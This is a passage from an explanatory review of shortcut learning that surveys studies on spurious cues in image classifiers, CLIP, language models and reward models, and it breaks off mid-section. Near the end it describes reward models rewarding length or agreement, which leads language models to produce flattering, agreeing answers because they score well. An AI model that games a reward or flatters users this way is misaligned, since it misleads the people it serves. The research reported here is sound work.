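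With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image from one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible features of these images would get almost every unaltered photograph wrong, yet the new network scored 43.7%. It must have learned something from the tiny adjustments that also helped it classify unaltered photographs.

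Two later papers limit the claim, but neither explains away the 43.7%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these features are, because truly useful features should also be enough for a network to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than using such features.

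The experiment only partly supports the view that chance determines which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. If so, nearly every network gets these features from the data. The experiment does support the broader point that people and networks can differ in which features they treat as important or meaningless, and that the network's choice can be just as accurate on the test. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want models to use features people recognise must build that preference into the training.

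One reply is that features matter because they affect how a model will perform in use, which the training set can't show. For example, the ink will be missing if the network examines patients before a doctor does. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs from the same source as their training images, so their results don't show that the tiny patterns would still be useful with a new camera. Models that perform equally well on held-out data can also soon perform differently in use. Suppose the farmer's device for measuring height breaks and returns readings that belong to other calves. The loss of the length-only model stays at 0.36, while that of the height-only model increases by a factor of 4.56 to 1.64, which is worse than always guessing the average age.

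This reply is right about which features should count, but the developer still has to know before deployment which features will keep their meaning. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour an application requires and designing stress tests for it, since performance on one stress test often gave little indication of performance on another.

### Whether representative subsets give the same ranking

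If the chance selection of one good model over another mattered more than the data, even very similar datasets could produce different rankings of features. Perera-Lago, Toscano-Durán and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Application of the representative measure approach*, using data on 107,210 simulated or recorded cases of vehicles travelling in a platoon. Each case had 23 features, such as speed, and the task was to predict whether the vehicles would collide.

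They call a subset ε-representative of a dataset if every example in the dataset has a counterpart in the subset with the same label and every feature value within ε. A smaller ε requires a closer match. Despite the name, this measures only coverage, because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of example is.

The researchers trained a decision tree on the full training set and on two random subsets, each a tenth of its size. They compared two feature rankings by averaging how many places each feature had moved.

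| Training data | ε | Tree's accuracy | Average shift in rank, tree | Average shift in rank, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | – | 87.4% | – | – |
| Subset 1 | 0.539 | 84.1% | 1.74 | 0.70 |
| Subset 2 | 0.655 | 84.0% | 1.83 | 1.82 |

XGBoost combines many trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. All these rankings are fairly close, given that two random orderings of 23 features would differ by 7.65 places on average. The same four features took the top four places in all six models. Lower down, one feature moved from 20th to 12th in a single tree.

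Across 100 subsets, ε had a rank correlation with the shift of 0.51 for single trees and 0.67 for XGBoost. Subsets with better coverage therefore tended to give more similar rankings, but coverage left much of the variation unexplained. Perera-Lago and colleagues also prove that a fixed tree has the same accuracy on a dataset and on a sufficiently close, evenly matched subset. They note that this does not guarantee that training on the subset would produce a similar tree.

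A ranking can mislead when two features are equally useful, because their order is then an accident and agreement about it means little. The researchers' smaller example shows this. It has two classes of points in two noisy rings, one inside the other, so by symmetry neither coordinate is more informative. The tree trained on all the training points gave the first coordinate 40% of the importance and the second 60%. One subset produced a split of 18% to 82%, and another an almost even split with the first coordinate barely ahead. The researchers counted the first subset as the better match because it kept the order, although its percentages were further from the original.

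The number of examples matters as well as their range. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model with poor accuracy can still rank features correctly. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 independent features whose true importance rose in equal steps, then made the model worse by removing either examples or features. Each time, they averaged the rankings over 100 resampled datasets.

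Removing examples scrambled the feature ranking, especially once the AUC fell below 0.8. (AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) Removing features left the order of the remaining ones almost unchanged, even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. A random sample from the right population can therefore still be too small to rank the features reliably.

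Lee and colleagues explain this by counting decisive examples. To learn that feature j matters more than feature i, a model needs examples in which the two disagree and the difference between them decides the label. They estimate roughly that the share of examples close enough to the threshold equals the difference in the two features' importance, where all importances add up to 1. With d such examples and features that are each present half the time, the chance of seeing both kinds of disagreement is

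1 − 2(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d

This is 12.5% for two examples and 89% for ten. Neighbouring features in the generated data differ in importance by 1/210, so it would take about 2,100 examples to get ten decisive ones on average. Comparing the most important feature with the least important would take only about 110. That fits the vehicle data, where the top features kept their ranks and the lower ones changed theirs.

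Of six real medical datasets, with between 198 and 1,569 patients each, only two showed a statistically significant difference between removing features and removing data, and those differences were in opposite directions. Correlated features are a plausible reason, because when one is removed, the others can substitute for it. When Lee and colleagues first removed strongly correlated features, the rankings usually became more stable under feature removal relative to data removal.

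### Reporting importance over many models

A checker who takes this view would not report a single model's ranking. Even the full range of a feature's importance over a Rashomon set can be unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows this with bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by drawing examples at random from the original with replacement. In one sample, the importance of a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across good models, so some of them did not need it. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make it essential. The paper proposes drawing many bootstrap samples, finding the good models for each, and reporting the distribution of a feature's importance over all of them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this for genetics and criminal justice, where people draw conclusions about the world from such rankings.

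A relatively small set of models can give much the same feature ranking as a far larger one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings from the best 10,000 trees with those from smaller sets. By a standard measure of rank agreement, the best 100 trees agreed well with the 10,000 on 17 datasets, while the single best tree did so on only five. Some software now makes comparing models routine. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows one model's top three features beside the features that most often rank highest among near-optimal models.

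Finding every good model is feasible for small trees and linear models, but Fisher and colleagues leave it as an open problem for neural networks. As a partial substitute, a developer can retrain a network with several random seeds and on several resampled datasets. D'Amour and colleagues warn that changing only the seed underestimates the variation, because developers also make arbitrary choices about learning rates, batch sizes and how to represent the data. Randomness in training also complicates training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a model. Retraining can't reveal a shortcut that every model uses, because the models' agreement would make the shortcut look like a well-established feature.

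## Does adding more or more varied data change what a model relies on?

When every retrained model relies on the same shortcut, developers usually try to fix it with more data. They can collect more examples of the same kind, change the balance of the existing groups, or add kinds of examples that are missing.

Adding a million more photographs to the cow and camel collection in the same proportions would leave the background more predictive than the shape. But adding just 28 cows on sand and 28 camels on grass would bring the background's predictivity below the shape's 90%, and the best possible classifier would then go by shape whenever the two disagreed.

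Real networks are not the best possible classifiers, and the four views imply different things about them:

| What decides the features | More of the same | Better balance | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | No change, since the proportions stay the same | Less reliance on the shortcut | Less reliance, if the new data break the link between shortcut and label |
| Ease of learning | Depends on the learner | Helps, but the core feature may stay unlearned | The model may move to the next easiest cue |
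| The final weighting | Better features, same wrong weights | A few hundred balanced examples are enough | Needed only if the network lacks the core feature |
| Chance | Equally good models remain equally good | Exceptions rule out some models | Rules out more of them |

### More examples of the same kind

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, varied the amount of data while keeping a shortcut in it. They trained reward models, which learn to score a robot's behaviour from pairs of attempts in which the better one is labelled. In their simulator, a robot arm faced two cubes, and the better attempt was always the one that handled the larger cube. The shortcut was colour, because the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers swapped the colours for the test.

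They trained on both tasks together, using a standard method and one that also used a reason for each preference ("the cube is larger"). The figures below show accuracy when the colours were swapped, where guessing would give 50%.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, standard method | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking, with reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
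| Placing, standard method | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, with reasons | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the standard method soon stops improving as comparisons are added, because the extra comparisons only reinforce the spurious feature. Their results only partly support this, since accuracy on placing peaked at 1,000 comparisons but accuracy on picking was still rising at 2,000, and each figure averages only three runs. Some improvement is to be expected, because a rule based on size works for both tasks, while one based on colour has to change with the task.

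Giving reasons for the comparisons helped more than adding comparisons. On picking, 200 comparisons with reasons did better than 2,000 without. The method turns each reason into a direction in the model's internal description of an attempt, trains the model to explain the preference along that direction, and penalises any difference between the two attempts in the rest of the score. Accuracy on picking still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons had reasons. The robot's recorded behaviour was the same in every case, so a developer who checked only how varied the recordings were would have missed what helped.

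More data can also make a network learn more slowly. In Paren's puzzles about odd and even sums, longer strings of bits make the rule harder to find. The table shows a transformer's results on 18-bit strings, first with 10,000 training steps for every dataset size, then with the number of steps proportional to dataset size.

| Training examples | Fixed steps, training accuracy | Fixed steps, test accuracy | Proportional steps, test accuracy |
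|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

When trained for 10,000 steps on 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the data without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples, the same number of steps was too few for it to fit even the training data. Plain layered networks, however, did benefit from more data within 10,000 steps. Going from 8,000 to 80,000 examples extended the longest string they could reliably handle from 16 bits to 22.

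Increasing training steps in proportion to the data removed most, but not all, of the transformer's problem. On 22-bit strings, it fitted 90.4% of 24,000 training examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, even with ten times as many steps on the larger set. Its test accuracy was still higher with the larger set, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. Paren also tried training on a tenth of the data before switching to all of it. Of the three schedules tested, the best spent 90% of the steps on the small subset.

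Those experiments had only one feature to learn. In another experiment, every string contained two features. The first was 8 bits long and had a predictivity of 85%, while the second varied in length from 6 to 12 bits and in predictivity from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case, provided the transformer's training steps increased with the amount of data. Adding examples did not change the proportions of the data, so a strict version of the data view cannot explain the improvement.

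More data can probably reduce memorisation, because memorising becomes harder as exceptions accumulate. Another of Paren's datasets had five easy features with a predictivity of 60% and one harder feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the plain networks and the transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to learn the harder feature once it had ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples improved the plain networks, but the transformer often did worse. The effect of adding more of the same data therefore depends heavily on the kind of model and how long it is trained.

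### How much balance is necessary

A developer can balance groups without collecting new data. Subsampling discards examples from the common groups until every group is as small as the rarest, and reweighting gives rare examples more influence on the loss. On Waterbirds, subsampling would keep 224 of 4,795 photographs, while reweighting would keep them all but count each waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as each landbird on land. In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues argued that such methods are competitive with more complex ones.

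Exact balance between groups in the training data is often unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a simple classifier would perform after training on each of 117,649 mixes of four groups. The balanced mix gave 92.1% accuracy on a balanced test, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%. Experiments with 343 mixes on each of four image and text datasets also found many unequal mixes that did about as well as the balanced one.

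If 90% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on grass, the four combinations of animal and ground are very unequal in size, but the ground carries no information about the animal, so a classifier gains nothing by using it. A developer who can't find many camels in the desert could therefore remove the shortcut by photographing more camels on grass.

Pan and colleagues also used their theory to choose how large each group should be. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, copying rare examples until the groups were equal barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Copying them towards an unequal mix chosen using the theory raised it to 54.1%. Discarding common examples to reach a mix chosen using the theory gave 84.8%. The published scores for discarding examples until the groups were equal can't be right, because the worst group's accuracy is higher than the average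 over all groups. The researchers picked starting mixes for which the theory predicted an advantage, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Memorisation may explain why copying did worse than discarding, since copies change the proportions but add no new exceptions.

### When a skewed dataset works better

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report a case where balanced training data seems to be the worst choice. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut matched the label, then tested the models on lists where it never did.

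The table gives the percentage of 30 runs that reached perfect accuracy on this test at some point in training. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the list.

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
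| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

As the shortcut became more reliable, one-layer networks (at least those with one head) learned the sum less often, as the data view would predict, but two-layer networks learned it more often.

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut has to saturate before the network can learn the sum. Once the network has learned the shortcut, examples that fit it almost stop affecting the weights, as in gradient starvation, while the exceptions still have large losses. A network with a second layer can learn the sum there, but a one-layer network has to use the same weights for both rules and stays with the shortcut. At a share of 50%, the shortcut never saturates, so this process does not start.

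Chou and Hoang used test sets of equal size to measure how hard exceptions and examples that fit the shortcut pull on the weights. In the 90% condition, exceptions pulled about 17 times as hard in two-layer, two-head networks and about 9 times as hard in one-layer, one-head networks. But examples that fit the shortcut outnumber exceptions nine to one in the training data, so at a ratio of 9 the two groups pull about equally hard in total. A network relying entirely on the shortcut would settle at this balance point. Exceptions have an advantage only when the ratio exceeds 9, and that excess may be a result of learning the sum as much as a cause. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

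Balancing the data removed the reason to use the shortcut, because a shortcut that is right half the time carries no information. The two-layer networks did not adopt it, but they still failed because they never learned the sum, which was the real rule.

Another possible explanation is that a network that learns this shortcut learns part of the real rule, since both require telling odd numbers from even ones. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads encode that distinction, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. Successful two-layer, two-head networks scored 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest, while the balanced networks scored 0.29. The benefit may not carry over to shortcuts such as a lake behind a duck, from which a network learns nothing comparable about ducks.

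Both explanations fit a second task, in which the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three and the shortcut was the remainder after dividing the first number by three. No two-layer network succeeded when the shortcut was right in a third of examples, the rate expected by chance. With two heads, a shortcut that was right less often than chance helped about as much as one that was right more often. In those networks, 93% of runs succeeded when the shortcut was right in 15% of examples, and 90% succeeded when it was right in half of them.

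The effect was much weaker when the shortcut in that task came from the largest number. No two-layer network then succeeded in more than 27% of runs, while a one-layer network reached 50%. With smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, two-layer networks with two heads learned the odd-or-even task at every share, including 50%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached perfect accuracy in the 90% condition, but 15 of those later lost it. Chou and Hoang did not test subsampling or reweighting, and their results give developers no reason to make realistic datasets more skewed.

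### New kinds of data and second shortcuts

New kinds of data can weaken a cue without removing it from the old data, as the bridge recordings for robots did. The cube experiments by Hwang and colleagues partly show this. A reward model trained on camera images of picking alone scored 16.7% when the colours were swapped, so it was mostly choosing by colour. Adding the pushing task, in which the larger cube was blue, made no difference. Training on four tasks, two with each colour link, raised the score to 53.3%, a large gain but still little better than guessing. The added tasks also increased the amount of data.

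The collection often contains a second shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues named this problem after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. They built UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time.

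They measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, compared with accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data. The first row of the table shows results for ordinary training, and the other rows show results for subsampling.

| Groups balanced | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
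| By background only | None | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| By object only | 60.2 points | None | 62.4 points |
| By both | 4.7 points | 0.3 points | 6.3 points |

Balancing the data by one cue removed the network's reliance on that cue but more than tripled the accuracy drop caused by the other. The makeup of the data explains much of this. In every 1,000 pictures, 50 have a misleading background and 50 have a misleading object. Balancing by background keeps about 100 pictures, of which only 5 have a misleading object. The object is as predictive as before, but the network can no longer rely on the background instead, and it has a tenth as many pictures showing that the object can mislead. Balancing did still improve accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading.

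Balancing by both cues worked best but kept only about 1% of the pictures, and accuracy on pictures with the cues in their training proportions fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Last-layer retraining did less harm but also helped less. When Li and colleagues balanced the data used to refit the last layer by background alone, the accuracy drop from misleading objects grew only from 11.3 to 13.6 points, but the drop from misleading backgrounds was still 9.8 points.

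Ease of learning mattered too. The two cues were equally predictive, but after one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Some methods that look for exceptions automatically, by training a network briefly and emphasising its mistakes, fail for this reason. The mistakes mainly reveal reliance on the background after one pass, but are more likely to reveal reliance on the object after two.

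Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. They made a test called ImageNet-W by placing a similar watermark on every validation photograph. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

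They then refitted the last layer of such a network on altered photographs. Adding watermarks at random reduced the overall drop from 25.4 points to 5.8. Changing the photographs' textures or backgrounds made the network less sensitive to those, but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. The evidence for a trade-off is weaker here than in UrbanCars, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three photographs.

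Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and combines the layers based on which alteration a new picture most resembles. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drops in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points while keeping 96.7% accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data. The remedy avoids the trade-off, but a developer has to know every shortcut in advance to make the altered pictures.

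### Removing examples and choosing them for coverage

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, propose removing a small part of the training data instead, without first identifying the spurious feature. They note that earlier work focused on strong shortcuts, which are easy to detect, such as one present in 97% of a class. They report state-of-the-art results on established tests with identifiable shortcuts. According to the university's announcement (NC State, 2025), removing the data has no significant adverse effects.

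If a few examples can teach a network a shortcut, the overall proportions in the training data are a poor guide to what it will learn. But removing examples is not safe in general. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) studied methods that discard supposedly redundant or uninformative examples and found that existing ones can produce highly biased classifiers. A developer may need to keep an uncommon photograph, such as one of a cow on sand.

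Other methods choose examples so that together they cover the data. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* argues that an example's value depends on what a developer has already chosen, since a near-copy adds almost nothing. Suppose a large collection has r equally common modes, meaning groups of examples that are interchangeable to the learner. A random choice of k examples covers on average

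r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)^k)

modes. With ten modes and ten choices, that is 6.5. A method that always picks from an uncovered mode reaches all ten.

On real images, the researchers used classes as a stand-in for modes. When they chose 100 unlabelled images from a 100-class collection, a coverage method covered 78 classes and led to 40.5% accuracy, while random choice covered 65 classes and led to 27.4%. Across six settings, the rank correlation between the number of classes covered and test accuracy averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.94.

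This is good evidence that coverage matters for accuracy, although some of the correlation is unavoidable because a model can hardly recognise a class it has never seen. It doesn't show whether coverage affects reliance on a shortcut. On Waterbirds, where the model's internal representation organises pictures mainly by background, choosing 20 pictures for coverage gave a worst-group accuracy of 21% to 23%, compared with 36% for choosing at random and 67% for balancing the true groups.

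Selecting data for variety can even reduce accuracy. When the researchers corrupted 30% of a collection, the coverage methods filled at least 97% of their selection with corrupted examples, because these were the most unusual, and accuracy fell to 1%. Filtering for quality before selecting for coverage gave 38.7% accuracy.

### When extra data help

Extra data most reliably reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when they break the correlation between the shortcut and the core feature, and when no other cue in the dataset is as easy to use. The data view is right about this, but it is less useful for predicting how many examples a developer needs, which depends on what the network memorises, how long it trains, and whether it can learn the core feature at all.

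More of the same data can help when a collection contains exceptions but too few to prevent memorisation. If the collection contains none, any improvement must come from the learner or from other information, such as the reasons in the cube experiments. Balancing the groups removes the benefit of using a known shortcut, but it can leave too few examples to learn from or leave a second shortcut in place.

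In UrbanCars, the developer had to identify both cues, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant, to remove them safely. A developer who knew only about the background could balance it perfectly, see the accuracy gap it caused disappear, and deploy a model that now depends on the object.

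## Do large models trained on broad data still rely on narrow cues?

The makers of UrbanCars knew both of its cues because they had added them. Nobody can list all the cues in billions of web pages and photographs, so the developers of large models can't balance them one by one. Many hope that the breadth of the data makes this unnecessary. A web-scale collection shows cows on beaches, in barns and on trucks, and its sources have different quirks, so perhaps no narrow cue stays useful enough for a model to rely on it.

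The best evidence that broad training data helps comes from CLIP, which lost about half as much accuracy as earlier models on a new version of the ImageNet test, apparently because its training images were more varied. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions do better than smaller ones. The paper also lists over 220 failures, some caused by spurious visual cues and others by ambiguous words such as "crane" or by writing in the picture.

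A shortcut stays just as predictive in a larger dataset if the proportion of exceptions to it is the same. Training large models on web data would therefore reduce their reliance on shortcuts only if the web contains a higher proportion of exceptions than smaller datasets do, or if large models make better use of the exceptions they see.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that the usual tests of CLIP's robustness target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst, provided the gap in accuracy exceeded five percentage points. The model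 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the harder backgrounds. The table shows five that trained on the same two billion images with captions.

| CLIP model, smallest first | Errors, easier background | Errors, harder background | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
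| ViT-H/14 | 14.3% | 26.9% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 13.2% | 26.7% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the shrinking difference that larger models are more robust, and report that this also holds for effective robustness. But the ratio between the error rates stays about the same. The largest model makes about half as many mistakes as the smallest on both kinds of background, and a harder background still nearly doubles its error rate. It may be better at recognising animals without depending any less on the background.

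More data of the same kind made little difference. Going from 400 million to two billion images reduced the gap for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Two collections that were filtered more carefully, with about one and two billion images, reduced it to 16.1 and 14.4 points respectively.

ImageNet models had smaller gaps than many CLIP models. For example, the gap for an ImageNet ViT-B/16 was 10.0 points. This is only weak evidence that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because a CLIP model's failures determined which animals and backgrounds went into the test. The older tests are biased in the other direction, against ImageNet models.

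A drop in accuracy may also have a cause other than the background, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out, and a model can be accurate without relying on the animal. For example, the CLIP model used to build the test recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of vultures in trees. Vultures spread their wings in flight and fold them when perched, so their shape probably changes with the background.

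All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures in which each class usually had its own background colour. CLIP's training objective protected against reliance on this cue no better than ordinary supervised training. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the loss function did not explain CLIP's robustness.

### Traces of the camera

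In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues from the camera and later processing that, unlike a background, people normally can't see. A lens, an exposure time or a level of JPEG compression leaves slight patterns in the pixels. Linear probes can detect these patterns in the outputs of many image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use.

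The patterns can act as shortcuts because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photographers at a match stand far from the players, so better sampling of the web would not remove the link between football and long focal lengths.

To measure reliance on JPEG compression, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar encodings. In one run, pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test picture and all others had different settings. In another, they reversed this. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects it.

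Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were consistently more sensitive than those trained on the standard version. Class and compression are also more strongly linked in ImageNet-21k, at 0.067 compared with 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because both values are low and the training methods differed slightly, the researchers also ran controlled experiments.

The researchers recompressed the standard ImageNet pictures with 22 combinations of compression settings, assigned each class one combination, and varied how often pictures in that class received it. A stronger link between class and compression settings made the trained network more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test pictures. It also made the camera manufacturer and resizing easier to infer from the network's output, although the researchers had not tied either to the classes.

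They then trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures. The sets differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the caption's topic.

| Set | Link between topic and camera settings |
|---|---|
| Chosen to strengthen the link | 0.396 |
| Random sample | 0.255 |
| Chosen to weaken the link | 0.166 |

Camera differences interfered most with the encoders trained on the set with the strongest link. The encoders trained on the set with the weakest link recognized ordinary pictures best, and camera differences tended to interfere with them less. The three sets were equal in size, so the difference must come from their makeup.

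This reliance was fairly easy to reduce. Blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made a network much less sensitive to how pictures were processed and which camera took them, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training against JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to other traces, whereas in UrbanCars removing one cue increased reliance on another. A likely reason for the difference is that blurring destroys many fine patterns at once.

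The released encoders in these tests, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, date from 2023 or earlier. DINOv2, which learns without captions or class labels, is among the least sensitive.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models can rely on the order of the parts of speech in a sentence, a cue that people rarely notice. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. For example, the template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with this template are about geography, a model can learn to answer with a country whatever the other words mean. One model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

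To find out whether a model uses the template or the meaning, Shaib and colleagues test five versions of a prompt:

- Exact: the wording used in training.
- Synonym: similar words in the same template, such as "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- Antonym: the same template with a word that breaks the meaning, such as "Where is Paris undefined?"
- Disfluent: the same template filled with random words.
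- Paraphrase: the same meaning in a different template, such as "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

The researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia about 10,225 subjects. The facts came from four domains (places, people, organisations and creative works), and each domain had its own template. The wording indicated only that two things were related, so that no word would give away the domain. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open language models already trained on trillions of words or parts of words. They then tested each model on facts in their usual template and in a template from another domain.

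The table shows the share of correct answers, first with the usual template and then with the other one.

| Parameters | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

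Changing the template roughly halved every model's accuracy on exact wordings, and the largest model lost the most. Within the usual domain, replacing a word with its opposite made almost no difference, though larger models handled paraphrases better. The pattern was the same whether or not the models had earlier been trained to follow instructions.

The disfluent prompts keep the template, so a model that used only parts of speech should still do well on them. Accuracy fell to 0.24 or less, so the models must also have used some of the words. When the wording is neutral, as in a prompt that Paris is related to something, only the subject and the template indicate which fact is wanted, so a model can do better by using the template. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a cue despite broad earlier training, but it doesn't show how often models learn one from ordinary training data.

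For that, Shaib and colleagues tested models without further training, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They counted a template as in-domain for a given input if the model answered the exact wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it did not. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, accuracy on synonym versions was as follows:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
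|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These drops are less convincing than they look. A model that gets a wording wrong is likely to get a close synonym wrong too, so sorting the templates this way would produce a drop even if the model had learned no link between template and domain. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 are also consistent with samples of fewer than ten prompts in each condition. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because OLMo 2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on these data. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and all four models are from 2024 or early 2025.

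### What reward models learn from human preferences

After a language model has learned from web text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. Many use a reward model, as in the cube experiments, but one that scores written answers instead of a robot's behaviour. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula is

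P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, but the formula doesn't include the reasons for those preferences. If people more often chose answers that were longer or agreed with them, a reward model can use length or agreement as a shortcut, and the language model then learns to produce answers with those traits because they score well.

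Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were built on language models from 2024 and 2025 with up to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and wordy right answers, which averaged 171 and 477 words respectively.

All five reward models responded to length, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the short answers, but usually chose the right answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

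Fein and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, though they measured only agreement. For each reward model, they kept the questions it could answer correctly, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt.

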